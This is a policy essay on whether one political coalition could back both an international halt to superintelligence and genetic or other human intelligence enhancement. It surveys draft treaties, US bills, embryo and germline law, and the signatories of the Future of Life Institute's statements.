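# Can one political coalition back both a halt to advanced AI and human enhancement?

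## The two-part plan and the argument that no coalition can back it

Some people who think advanced artificial intelligence threatens human survival propose a two-part plan. Governments would first halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Scientists would then use the time to raise human intelligence, by genetic or other means, so that more capable people could later work out how to build such an AI safely. The plan's best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, and the mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Benson-Tilsen spent seven years at MIRI before concluding that nobody alive is smart enough to solve the problem, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026).

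The two halves of the plan seem to appeal to different people. Bioconservatives, who may be religious or secular, hold that technology should heal people but not otherwise change human nature or capacities, and many of them want AI slowed down. Transhumanists hold that people should be free to exceed present human limits, and many of them also dislike limits on AI. This division is the basis for an argument that no single political coalition could back the whole plan.

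### Why anyone wants both

The plan starts from pessimism about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) judged it very unlikely that researchers would make enough progress in time to prevent human extinction, and so put an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI at the top of its objectives. The enhancement half is in a footnote. Soares and Yudkowsky believe that humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and should enhance itself first and leave the job to the smarter people who result. (Others at MIRI have more hope for alignment research, so this is not quite an institutional doctrine.)

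In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's researchers to alchemists, who could not tell the feeling of understanding from actual understanding. People can usually recover from that sort of mistake, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect no second try with superintelligence. They suggest that people a step or two beyond Einstein might catch their own rationalisations and stop expecting bad ideas to work. Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, adds an indirect benefit, which is that if millions of geniuses were already curing cancer, there would be less reason to gamble on AI to do it.

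None of them claims certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares call the prospects very uncertain and want other non-AI paths explored as well. One reader of MIRI's update objected that unenhanced people sometimes make sudden conceptual leaps, as Einstein did. Beren (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, doubts that highly enhanced humans would be easier to align than machines.

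The two halves of the plan also depend on each other. Children with enhanced genomes need 15 or 20 years to grow up, and Benson-Tilsen (2026), in *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, concedes that the genetic route is almost useless if AGI (artificial general intelligence, here a system able to improve itself and take over) arrives within 15 years. He then supposes that each year carries a 5% chance of AGI, given that none has come before. The chance of getting through 40 years without AGI is then 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, and the chance of getting through 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If enhanced people could remove the danger in year 40 instead of year 50, they would cut the total risk by about five percentage points, or by about one if the yearly chance were 10%. He takes this as a case for starting now. But with a 5% yearly chance, AGI arrives within 40 years in 87% of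 cases, so enhancement can do little alone. If a halt lowered the yearly chance to 1%, the odds of reaching year 40 without AGI would rise to 67%.

### Superintelligence and the grades of AI restraint

Most campaigners use "superintelligence" roughly as the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* does, to mean AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Lawmakers need a definition they can apply before such a system exists, and their definitions vary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, defines it operationally as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that ability, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

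In the United States, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 sets a lower bar for superintelligence. Their summary, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A system could meet that test and still fall well short of outperforming everyone at nearly everything. Since this autumn, President Trump has also used "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*, so a politician who praises or denounces superintelligence may be talking about chatbots.

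AI restraint covers any policy that slows, pauses or prohibits the development of more capable AI. These differences matter because someone who supports one such policy may reject a stricter one.

Slowing AI means that development continues at a lower speed. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of the largest AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". According to Berliner Zeitung's *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz*, the signatories ask the US government to work with other states to develop tools for slowing development if necessary. They are requesting the ability to slow development and leave open when to use it.

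A conditional pause stops development until a stated condition is met. The Sanders–Casar bill includes one, under which developers could not train or modify systems above a computing threshold until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the House version's threshold as 10²⁵ arithmetic operations used in training. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that one protester at a Pause AI UK march in London in November wanted a moratorium on training the larger systems until people can do it safely. A department can meet the bill's condition by hiring staff and writing rules, but nobody knows how long it would take to meet the protester's condition.

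A prohibition forbids a kind of system outright, with or without conditions for lifting the ban. Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence permanently, in addition to their pause. The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's statement want a prohibition that lasts until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, which is a tenth of the House bill's figure and less than some existing models used. They would also require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and they expect that the halt could last decades.

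The two-part plan needs this last kind of prohibition, one that lasts a long time but can be lifted. MIRI would consider it "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence. A truly permanent ban would achieve the halt but remove the plan's reason for human enhancement. The disagreement over whether the ban should ever end can stay hidden as long as nobody is close to lifting it.

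### Routes to enhancement

Human enhancement means using technology to raise a human capacity beyond what health requires. Here that capacity is mainly intelligence, and the methods for raising it differ in what they change and in who inherits the change.

In embryo selection, a clinic creates several embryos by IVF and tests their DNA without altering it, and the parents choose which one to transfer. For traits such as intelligence, the test produces a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Benson-Tilsen (2024), in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, cites scores that explain more than 12% of the variance in IQ. That implies a correlation of about 0.35 (the square root of 0.12) between score and IQ, so a score one standard deviation higher should raise IQ by about a third of a standard deviation, or five points. By a rough calculation,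 choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos from one couple would then gain perhaps five or six points at most, because siblings vary less than strangers do.

That is far less than the plan needs. Benson-Tilsen wants many people to be seven standard deviations above the average, a level he estimates one person in 10¹² reaches. He hopes to select for ten standard deviations on the score, which by the same ratio would raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. A child of average parents would still be less than halfway to seven.

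Germline editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm, so that descendants inherit the result. One method would edit stem cells with CRISPR, a tool for altering DNA at chosen points, and then derive an embryo from them. Benson-Tilsen says the main obstacle is the cell's epigenomic state, the chemical marking that governs which genes are active. Nobody yet fully knows how to set it so that a healthy child develops. He also discusses iterated meiotic selection, in which technicians would recombine and select cells over many rounds in culture. This method is hard to classify because it doesn't rewrite any genes, yet it produces a genome the parents would never have produced through ordinary reproduction. He calls germline engineering the approach "that will work" and also the most politically contentious.

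Somatic enhancement alters the body or brain of a living person, and the person's children do not inherit it. Gene editing in adult brains might, Benson-Tilsen thinks, add two or three standard deviations on optimistic assumptions. Brain implants have fewer than 10⁴ connections, and he guesses that a major effect on problem-solving would take more than 10⁶, with electrodes that don't kill the neurons around them. Adults can consent, which embryos can't, and nobody has to wait for them to grow up. But each experiment could take months or years, and he doubts that the adult route would prove faster without something on the scale of the Manhattan Project. (Soares and Yudkowsky have also mentioned uploading, the running of a human mind on a computer, which fits none of these categories and which Benson-Tilsen considers very dangerous.)

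All these estimates come from an advocate who says in Benson-Tilsen (2026), *New cause area: human intelligence amplification*, that he is not a trained biologist. They are better evidence of what the plan's supporters hope for than of what is biologically possible.

### Treatment, enhancement and the dementia case

Treatment restores or protects health, while enhancement raises a capacity beyond what health requires. Clear cases are setting a broken leg, which is treatment, and adding 50 IQ points to a healthy child, which is enhancement.

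A couple with several healthy embryos might choose the one with the lowest genetic risk of dementia. Nobody is ill, and the disease, if it ever comes, is most of a lifetime away, so the choice isn't treatment if treatment means curing somebody. But vaccination doesn't cure anybody either, and few people would call it an enhancement, because its purpose is to prevent disease. By that reasoning, the couple's choice is prevention and belongs with treatment rather than enhancement.

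Preventing disease can be hard to distinguish from enhancement. The APOE gene has three common versions. One raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, the most common carries ordinary risk, and one lowers it. Parents who avoid the risky version give their child ordinary odds. Parents who choose the protective version give their child better odds, and quite possibly a better memory at 85 than many people of that age have. That is an enhancement if health means what is typical of the species, but not if it means the absence of disease. The second definition seems better, since dementia is no healthier for being common among the very old. But even that definition can fail to separate prevention from enhancement. If a variant protected against dementia by building a brain with more capacity to lose, the same change would prevent disease and raise intelligence, and only the parents' purpose would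 distinguish the two.

Benson-Tilsen says that the technology for lowering disease risk is almost identical to the technology for raising intelligence, apart from the specific genes. People who object to discarding embryos, or to any inherited alteration, would therefore object even when the aim is to prevent dementia, though people who object to parents ordering cleverer children may not. Benson-Tilsen guesses that opinion divides about 45 to 55 on using the technology against disease and 30 to 70 on using it for intelligence. He also avoids the word "enhancement" because he thinks it presumes some notion of who counts as better.

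### The incompatibility argument

The argument that no coalition can back the plan has four premises.

- (P1) A lasting halt needs a broad coalition.
- (P2) The groups that supply the breadth oppose enhancement.
- (P3) Most organised supporters of enhancement oppose a halt.
- (P4) The plan needs one coalition to back both halves.

Therefore no coalition can carry the plan.

The argument depends heavily on what "oppose" means. A group can back a policy by working for it, tolerate it by not acting against it, or block it by working to prevent it. A church that would never endorse embryo selection but doesn't try to stop it harms the plan far less than one that lobbies for a ban. Evidence that a group disapproves of enhancement doesn't show which of these stances it takes.

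The evidence relevant to P1 concerns how far a halt must reach and how long it must last. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead it and admit that the political will does not yet exist. They also point out that people may support a halt because they worry about unemployment or war, for example, rather than misaligned AI. The fate of actual bills also matters. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, and according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, Sanders plans to revive the bill in January. If one party could pass such a law and later majorities kept it, P1 would look weaker.

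P2 holds only if the halt depends on certain groups and those same groups oppose enhancement. Lists of endorsers help show whether the halt depends on a group. Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America. Religious teaching, resolutions, lobbying records and polls of members help show whether a group opposes enhancement, though its leaders and members may well differ. Wording can also be evidence, if read carefully. The declaration on *Say No To Reckless AI*, a campaign page from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, criticizes an influential fringe that "advocates altering or replacing humanity itself". One would have to ask the declaration's signatories whether they take "altering" to include a couple choosing among embryos.

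The evidence for P3 is the published positions, donations and signatures of companies, funders, researchers and transhumanist societies. Interpreting it requires a judgement about who counts as organised, and silence about AI policy is not opposition to a halt. Soares, Yudkowsky and Benson-Tilsen are clear exceptions, but P3 can still be true because it is only about "most" supporters. The argument fails, however, if the exceptions are a large enough minority to form a coalition behind both parts of the plan.

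P4 is a claim about political strategy, so polls alone can't settle it. It also depends on whether different coalitions could carry the two halves, at different times or in different countries, and on what has happened when movements tried something similar. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect deny the premise. They invite people who reject enhancement to join them in shutting down frontier AI development now, and to argue afterwards about whether enhancement should be illegal or subsidised. Benson-Tilsen's reasoning weighs against that delay. He regards a pause as wasted if it brings no progress towards a lasting solution. His own solution is supposed to come from children who would need most of two decades to grow up, so putting off the argument over enhancement would mean the halt has to last longer.

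## What each half of the plan needs from law and politics

The two halves of the plan need different things from legislators, and a group can help or harm either half without meaning to. Both points count against P4, the premise that one coalition must back both halves, which seems natural because the plan's advocates present them together.

Backing a policy usually means passing a statute, ratifying a treaty or winning a budget, while blocking one may only mean defending an existing ban. The effect of toleration depends on existing law, because indifferent legislators let a legal activity continue but also leave a ban in place. An American voter who never thinks about embryos therefore helps embryo selection a little and hinders germline editing a little.

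### What a halt has to enact

Neither the United States nor China forbids training ever more capable AI, so a halt would need new law, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows how much. Besides the ceiling on new training runs, governments would cap further training of existing models at 10²³ operations, because developers have already released many of those models and nobody can recall them. Each state would have to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors (about $500,000 worth in 2025), bring it into a declared facility within 120 days, and update its register at least every 90 days. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give written approval before any run above 10²² operations began. Factories would have to stop making AI chips if inspectors couldn't track the output.

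The 16-chip limit comes from the training limits. Sixteen H100s, running at a realistic half of their peak speed, would reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore train a model that requires approval without getting it, but could hardly train a forbidden one.

These limits would weaken every year unless governments also restricted research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹, below the level that anyone would be monitoring. So the draft also bans research on better training methods for general-purpose AI and on more efficient AI chips, and it forbids states to fund, teach or publish this research.

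In the United States, much of this would need new statutes. Scher and colleagues note that Congress passed an act in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that the government could take chips for public use if it paid compensation. Their precedent for controlling research is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some nuclear information secret by default even when private citizens produce it. They concede that this rule's constitutionality is unresolved. If a president submitted the agreement as a treaty, two-thirds of the Senate would have to consent, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. This supports P1, at least for a halt by treaty, though one party might pass the Sanders–Casar bill alone.

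A domestic law would not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. They judged in mid-2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree. They predict that leaders would agree if they understood the danger, but they offer no example of leaders giving up such a valuable technology because of a warning. In the meantime, they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the more burdensome obligations later.

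So a halt needs a great deal of backing, but its backers don't have to agree about human enhancement. The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for ending the halt include an alignment field with years of successes, a consensus that its methods work, controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. They don't specify who should do the alignment research or how intelligent the researchers should be, so supporters and opponents of enhancement could sign the same text.

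The two halves do overlap at one point in the draft. The draft would allow restrictions on other approaches to AI if these seem likely to lead to superintelligence, and one example it gives is connectomics, the mapping of the wiring of brains. Uploading would depend on such maps, and ambitious brain implants might use them. Medical research with a specific application would remain unrestricted, so an ordinary implant trial could probably continue.

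The two halves also differ in how many countries must cooperate. A halt fails if one country capable of developing advanced AI carries on, whereas enhancement can start in any one country that permits it.

### Embryo selection

American parents can already choose among IVF embryos by predicted intelligence. Two companies, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, began selling such predictions in 2025. No federal statute limits which traits a clinic may test for, and laboratories can sell embryo tests without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In March 2025, a federal court in Texas struck down an FDA rule that would have phased in oversight of tests that laboratories develop themselves.

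In the United States, embryo selection can continue as long as lawmakers don't ban it, even if the public disapproves. Its supporters don't have to win a vote. A ban in one state wouldn't achieve much, since patients can travel to another.

In Britain, by contrast, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act lets clinics test embryos only for listed purposes, chiefly to avoid serious illness or disability, so they may not rank healthy embryos by a score for intelligence. Germany allows testing only where there is a high risk of serious hereditary disease, miscarriage or stillbirth. Supporters in either country would need enough political backing to persuade parliament to change the law. But the plan could do without both countries as long as American clinics stay open.

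Choosing among one couple's embryos adds only a few IQ points, far fewer than the plan needs. Large gains would need something like Benson-Tilsen's iterated meiotic selection, with its many rounds of selection in cell culture. British law rules this out, because the eggs and sperm that clinics use must come from a person's ovaries or testes. American law is less clear. The FDA would almost certainly claim authority over embryos from laboratory-grown eggs, but the wording of the restriction on editing doesn't settle whether a genome that technicians assembled by selection counts as a "modification".

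### Germline editing

That restriction is a rider, a condition that Congress attaches to an agency's yearly funding. A company that wanted to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo would first need to file an investigational new drug application, a request to test a new product in people. Normally a trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects. Under the rider, the FDA may not spend money to receive an application for research in which someone deliberately gives a human embryo a heritable genetic modification, and no such application may take effect. As a result, the 30 days never begin and the agency never considers whether the procedure is safe.

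The rider creates no crime, and privately funded scientists may edit embryos in the laboratory if they don't try to start a pregnancy. (A separate rider, the Dickey–Wicker amendment, has barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos since 1996.) The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) describes heritable editing as "presently banned in the United States", which is right about the effect but makes the law sound stronger than it is.

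Congress first passed the rider in December 2015 and has kept renewing it. It is section 734 of the 2027 funding bill, which the House passed on June 4, 2026, according to Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026) in *Riders on the Storm Part 1*. They suggest that the section "may represent a step into more prohibitive constraints in the future". That seems to overstate how new it is, since Congress had been passing much the same words for a decade. By late October the Senate had taken no comparable floor action on any 2027 funding bill, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026).

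Deadlock in Congress usually preserves a funding condition that expires every year. When Congress can't agree on a budget, it usually passes a stopgap that continues the previous year's funding and terms. The July draft of the latest one, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Making continuing appropriations for fiscal year 2027, and for other purposes* (2026), would have continued the FDA's 2026 funding act "under the authority and conditions provided in such Acts", including its riders. President Trump signed a stopgap on September 2 that runs to December 11, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*. To end the restriction, somebody has to get a funding bill without it through both chambers and past the president.

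The best chance to drop the rider may come when control of Congress changes. Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* notes that another funding extension past January 3 would leave the negotiations to a new Congress, which could reopen policy provisions. But a Democratic House had this chance in 2019, when an appropriations subcommittee left the rider out of its draft, and the full committee put it back within weeks. No movement for human enhancement had demanded the change, and few members wanted to defend leaving the rider out.

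Without the rider, the FDA would put proposed germline editing trials through ordinary review instead of refusing them automatically, but it could still refuse them on safety grounds.

Other countries have gone further than withholding review. Article 13 of the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 allows doctors to alter a human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and never with the aim of changing the genome of descendants. It therefore bans editing an embryo to protect a child from dementia as well as editing one to raise intelligence. About 30 European states have ratified the convention. Britain and Germany have not, but Britain bars clinics from transferring an embryo whose nuclear DNA has been altered, and Germany has made germline modification a crime since 1990. In Canada, germline modification has been punishable by up to ten years in prison since 2004. China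 made it a crime in 2021 to implant an edited embryo.

A halt most needs the agreement of the United States and China, and both prevent germline editing from reaching patients. The plan's supporters would have to ask at least one of them to relax that policy, or find a smaller country willing to ignore the disapproval of both.

### The call for a ten-year moratorium

Gene therapy scientists and companies want these laws tightened. In May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT) and the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. They asked governments to strengthen legal prohibitions, and they wanted researchers who do unsanctioned work to lose academic and financial rewards and access to equipment, materials and regulatory pathways. Bruce Levine, a past president of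 ISCT, said scientists lack the tools to make the procedure safe "now and for at least the next 10 years". David Barrett, who runs the American society, saw no compelling medical need for it.

The societies also had an interest to protect, because their members treat living patients with gene therapies that don't affect descendants. Their declaration warns that premature germline editing could damage the credibility of the whole field. The call has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes, but the societies meant it to guide national legislatures. After news reports of commercial efforts to make heritable editing acceptable, they restated their position in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) and asked for "enforceable global governance". In August 2026, Smith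 and Hunt repeated the call in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, citing a lack of medical need, unproven safety, and unresolved ethical and governance problems.

These professional bodies are trying to block germline editing, and their objections don't depend on any view about AI. They would still ask legislators to forbid it even if every religious group in a halt coalition agreed to stop opposing it.

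The moratorium might set the plan back less than it seems to. If it ended on time in 2035 and the first edited children were born a year later, they would turn 15 in 2051 and 20 in 2056. A halt that began in 2027 would then have to hold for 24 to 29 years, which fits the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind. If Levine is right about the science, those ten years would have passed without a safe procedure anyway. If he is wrong, the ten extra years of waiting would remove about 10% of the plan's chance of success at the 1% yearly chance of AGI supposed earlier for a world with a halt, and about 40% at a 5% yearly chance.

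That calculation assumes that the moratorium ends. A moratorium on editing, like a halt to AI, attracts people who disagree about whether it should end. When scientists called for one in *Nature* in 2019, after He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins in China, the lead author, Eric Lander, stressed that the moratorium was not the goal. The Center for Genetics and Society supported the call in *Moratorium on Germline Gains Momentum*, but believed that careful deliberation would lead to a permanent ban.

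Some people who campaign for a halt to AI also find the restraint on germline work instructive. Malo Bourgon, who leads MIRI, discussed an international AI agreement on the Clearer Thinking podcast in May 2026. The description of the episode, *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), lists germline engineering alongside nuclear and chemical weapons as a case that may teach something about technological restraint and its limits. Scher and colleagues cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed not to perform certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. This is awkward for supporters of the whole plan, because they would eventually need to lift the restraint on germline work, which is one of their examples of humanity declining to use a powerful technology.

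### Somatic enhancement

A company that wanted to sell a drug, gene therapy or brain implant to healthy adults would need ordinary FDA approval, which requires evidence that the product is safe and effective for its stated purpose. That purpose doesn't have to be treating a disease, because American law's definition of a drug includes anything other than food that its maker intends to affect the structure or function of the body. But reviewers weigh benefits against risks, and healthy people have less to gain. Reviewers would therefore accept far less risk in an implant for a healthy engineer than in one for a paralysed patient.

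Developers can partly avoid this problem by starting with patients. Once the FDA has approved a product for one condition, doctors are generally allowed to use it for other purposes. A treatment that slowed Alzheimer's disease could win approval, and healthy people might then ask for it in the hope of thinking better. Nobody would have had to run trials to find out whether it helped them.

Legislators already back the medical work this route would rely on. Newberger and colleagues report that the House committee behind section 734 also wants flexible trial designs for Alzheimer's treatments. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology lists report language encouraging the FDA to keep improving the pathways for genetically modified cell therapies. The moratorium's sponsors also praise gene editing in patients. All of them support treatment and none has endorsed enhancement,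 but enhancement would use much the same laboratories, surgical methods and safety data.

Europe is less permissive about gene editing. Article 13 of the convention allows changes to the genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease. This limit applies to adults as well as embryos, so a consenting adult in a country that has ratified the convention could not lawfully have genes edited simply to become cleverer. The article does not cover drugs and implants that leave the genome alone.

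### Whether toleration would last

One objection is that people tolerate enhancement only while they hardly notice it. Few parents choose embryos by predicted intelligence, those who do pay for it themselves, and the effect is too small for a neighbour to see. If the procedure produced obviously cleverer children, or governments paid for it, groups that had ignored enhancement might try to ban it.

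Some history supports this. Congress passed its rider in the same year that Chinese scientists first reported editing human embryos. China made implantation a crime after He's announcement, and the gene-therapy societies spoke up again when companies began to show interest. Public funding would bring the conflict sooner, because a legislature can ignore a private clinic for decades but has to vote on a budget.

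Defenders of the plan can reply that all these reactions were to editing. Doctors have tested embryos since about 1990 without provoking a federal ban. IVF caused alarm when the first baby conceived that way was born in 1978, but it became more acceptable as people grew familiar with it. Opponents may even settle for keeping their taxes out of a practice. Under Dickey–Wicker, Congress has refused to fund embryo research for three decades, yet private embryo research has remained legal under federal law.

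The reply is convincing for embryo selection as American clinics now sell it, but much weaker for the methods that could produce the people the plan calls for. Those methods are already banned or face calls for bans, they may need a research programme too large for private donors to fund, and their success would be visible by design. The plan's advocates also say publicly that they want enhanced people to solve a problem on which human survival depends. If they ask for a halt lasting decades on those grounds, people will probably look into the enhancement work it is meant to allow time for.

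P4 is therefore too strong. A halt needs committed backers in many countries, but some routes to enhancement need none, and the backers of the others can be different people in another country. The plan would fail if the halt depended on a group that was also ready to use its influence to block the stronger routes. The table shows how much legislative action each route needs under the law of late 2026.

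| Route | Present law | Backing or toleration |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection for intelligence | No federal limit in the United States on the traits that clinics may test. Britain and Germany allow testing only for serious medical reasons. | Toleration in the United States. Backing in Britain and Germany, to change the statutes. |
| Iterated selection of cells in culture | Uncertain in the United States, where the FDA would probably claim authority. Unlawful for reproduction in Britain. | Toleration by American legislators, plus the FDA's consent, if the rider doesn't apply. Backing if it does, and in Britain. |
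| Germline editing | A yearly rider stops the FDA from receiving applications; the current stopgap runs to December 11, 2026. Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention and national laws in Britain, Germany, Canada and China forbid it for reproduction. | Backing, to remove the rider or repeal a ban. After that, a regulator's consent and continued toleration. |
| Somatic enhancement by drugs, gene therapy or implants | Ordinary FDA approval in the United States. States bound by Article 13 allow changes to an adult's genes only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease. | Toleration by American legislators, plus the FDA's consent. Backing for genetic enhancement in states bound by Article 13. |

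## Who has joined the calls to halt superintelligence

Two documents from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned on large technological risks since 2014, are the best evidence that somebody can assemble a broad coalition for a halt. Without such a coalition, the plan would fail on P1 alone. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, described the signatories of the institute's Statement on Superintelligence as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The institute followed it with the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March 2026. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, wrote that she had never seen a wider range of signatories on one political document.

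### The Statement on Superintelligence

The institute published the statement on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably", and until the project has "strong public buy-in". A preface lists dangers from economic obsolescence to human extinction, but signatories don't have to say which they believe in. They also don't commit to any particular law or computing limit, or to a way of deciding when scientists have reached consensus.

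People with different intentions have therefore signed the statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who calls the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and thinks it only requires adequate safety measures. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, calls the creation of superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary" as well as dangerous, so proof of safety might not satisfy him. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi interprets the statement as ruling out any action with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence. On that view, people can sign without asking for any specific near-term policy.

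The requirement for public buy-in could make the two-part plan harder to carry out. Even if enhanced researchers convinced other scientists that superintelligence was safe, they would still have to convince the public, and people who disliked enhancement might not trust them.

On launch day, Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* reported more than 800 signatures, and the Future of Life Institute claimed over 15,000 by that evening. Soon afterwards thezvi reported 32,214, and in late 2025 the Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000. The Future of Life Institute's list of open letters showed 134,015 in June 2026. The statement's own site has also shown an undated total of 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Anyone can sign online, though the institute filters out spam and duplicates. Even the largest total is tiny compared with the American electorate,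 so a politician would learn more from the prominent names than from the count.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Declaration came out of a private meeting in a New Orleans hotel on 26–28 January 2026. About 90 people attended, according to Nguyen, and none knew who else was coming until they walked into the room. They included church leaders, union officials, progressive organisers and supporters of President Trump. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute told Nguyen that the institute had deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry, because companies have the size and money to dominate such discussions. The institute had involved industry figures in 2017, when Sam Altman and Elon Musk signed its principles for AI research.

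Each position in the Declaration won approval from at least 94% of attendees. That is striking for such a mixed group, though agreement is easier to reach when an organiser chooses the guests and the principles are general.

*"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) describes the Declaration's 33 principles, most of which have nothing to do with superintelligence. Those cover topics such as monopolies, privacy, children's attachment to chatbots, the labelling of AI-generated content and the criminal liability of executives. One principle repeats the Statement's call for a prohibition on superintelligence, with the same two conditions for lifting it. The signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, so a parents' group could endorse the Declaration out of concern about chatbots and have no firm opinion about superintelligence. An endorsement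 of the Declaration is therefore weaker evidence of support for a halt than a signature on the Statement, which asks for nothing else.

More than 40 organisations backed the Declaration when it appeared on 4 March 2026, according to Pplware's *Líderes mundiais assinam nova Declaração Pró-Humana sobre a IA*. By 23 November 2026, the list on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* had grown to 313 organisations and 908 individuals. Ekō collects signatures from the public in a separate petition. The table groups some of the prominent names on both documents by type.

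| Type | Statement on Superintelligence | Pro-Human AI Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists and economists | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Frank Wilczek, John Mather, Daron Acemoğlu | Bengio, Russell, Acemoğlu |
| Unions and labour bodies | None among the names in the institute's release | American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, AFL-CIO Tech Institute |
| Faith leaders and bodies | Johnnie Moore, Walter Kim, Paolo Benanti | Moore, Kim, Congress of Christian Leaders, G20 Interfaith Forum Association |
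| Conservative media and groups | Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck | Bannon, Beck, Institute for Family Studies |
| Progressive groups and figures | None among the names in the institute's release | Progressive Democrats of America, Public Citizen, Common Cause, Ralph Nader |
| Company founders and executives | Richard Branson, Steve Wozniak | Branson, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI |
| Former officials | Susan Rice, Mike Mullen, Mary Robinson | Rice |

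The well-known signatories of the Statement are mostly individuals. Kim leads the National Association of Evangelicals and Benanti advises the pope on AI, but neither can commit a church by signing his own name. The Declaration has more political weight in this respect because its supporters include unions and advocacy groups, which have members, staff and lobbyists. But some of this institutional support is narrower than it looks. One supporter, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, is separate from the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. Nguyen's article carries a correction because the organisers had wrongly listed the federation itself.

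Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, gave Nguyen a practical reason for wanting such varied allies. Her union could press lawmakers about child safety by itself, but she thought lawmakers would get nervous only if other unions, religious organisations and some political opponents joined in.

### Altering or replacing humanity

The Declaration's preamble condemns a "race to replace" people, in which machines take over their work, their relationships and finally their decisions. It adds that "an influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself." According to the preamble, the coalition rejects this path.

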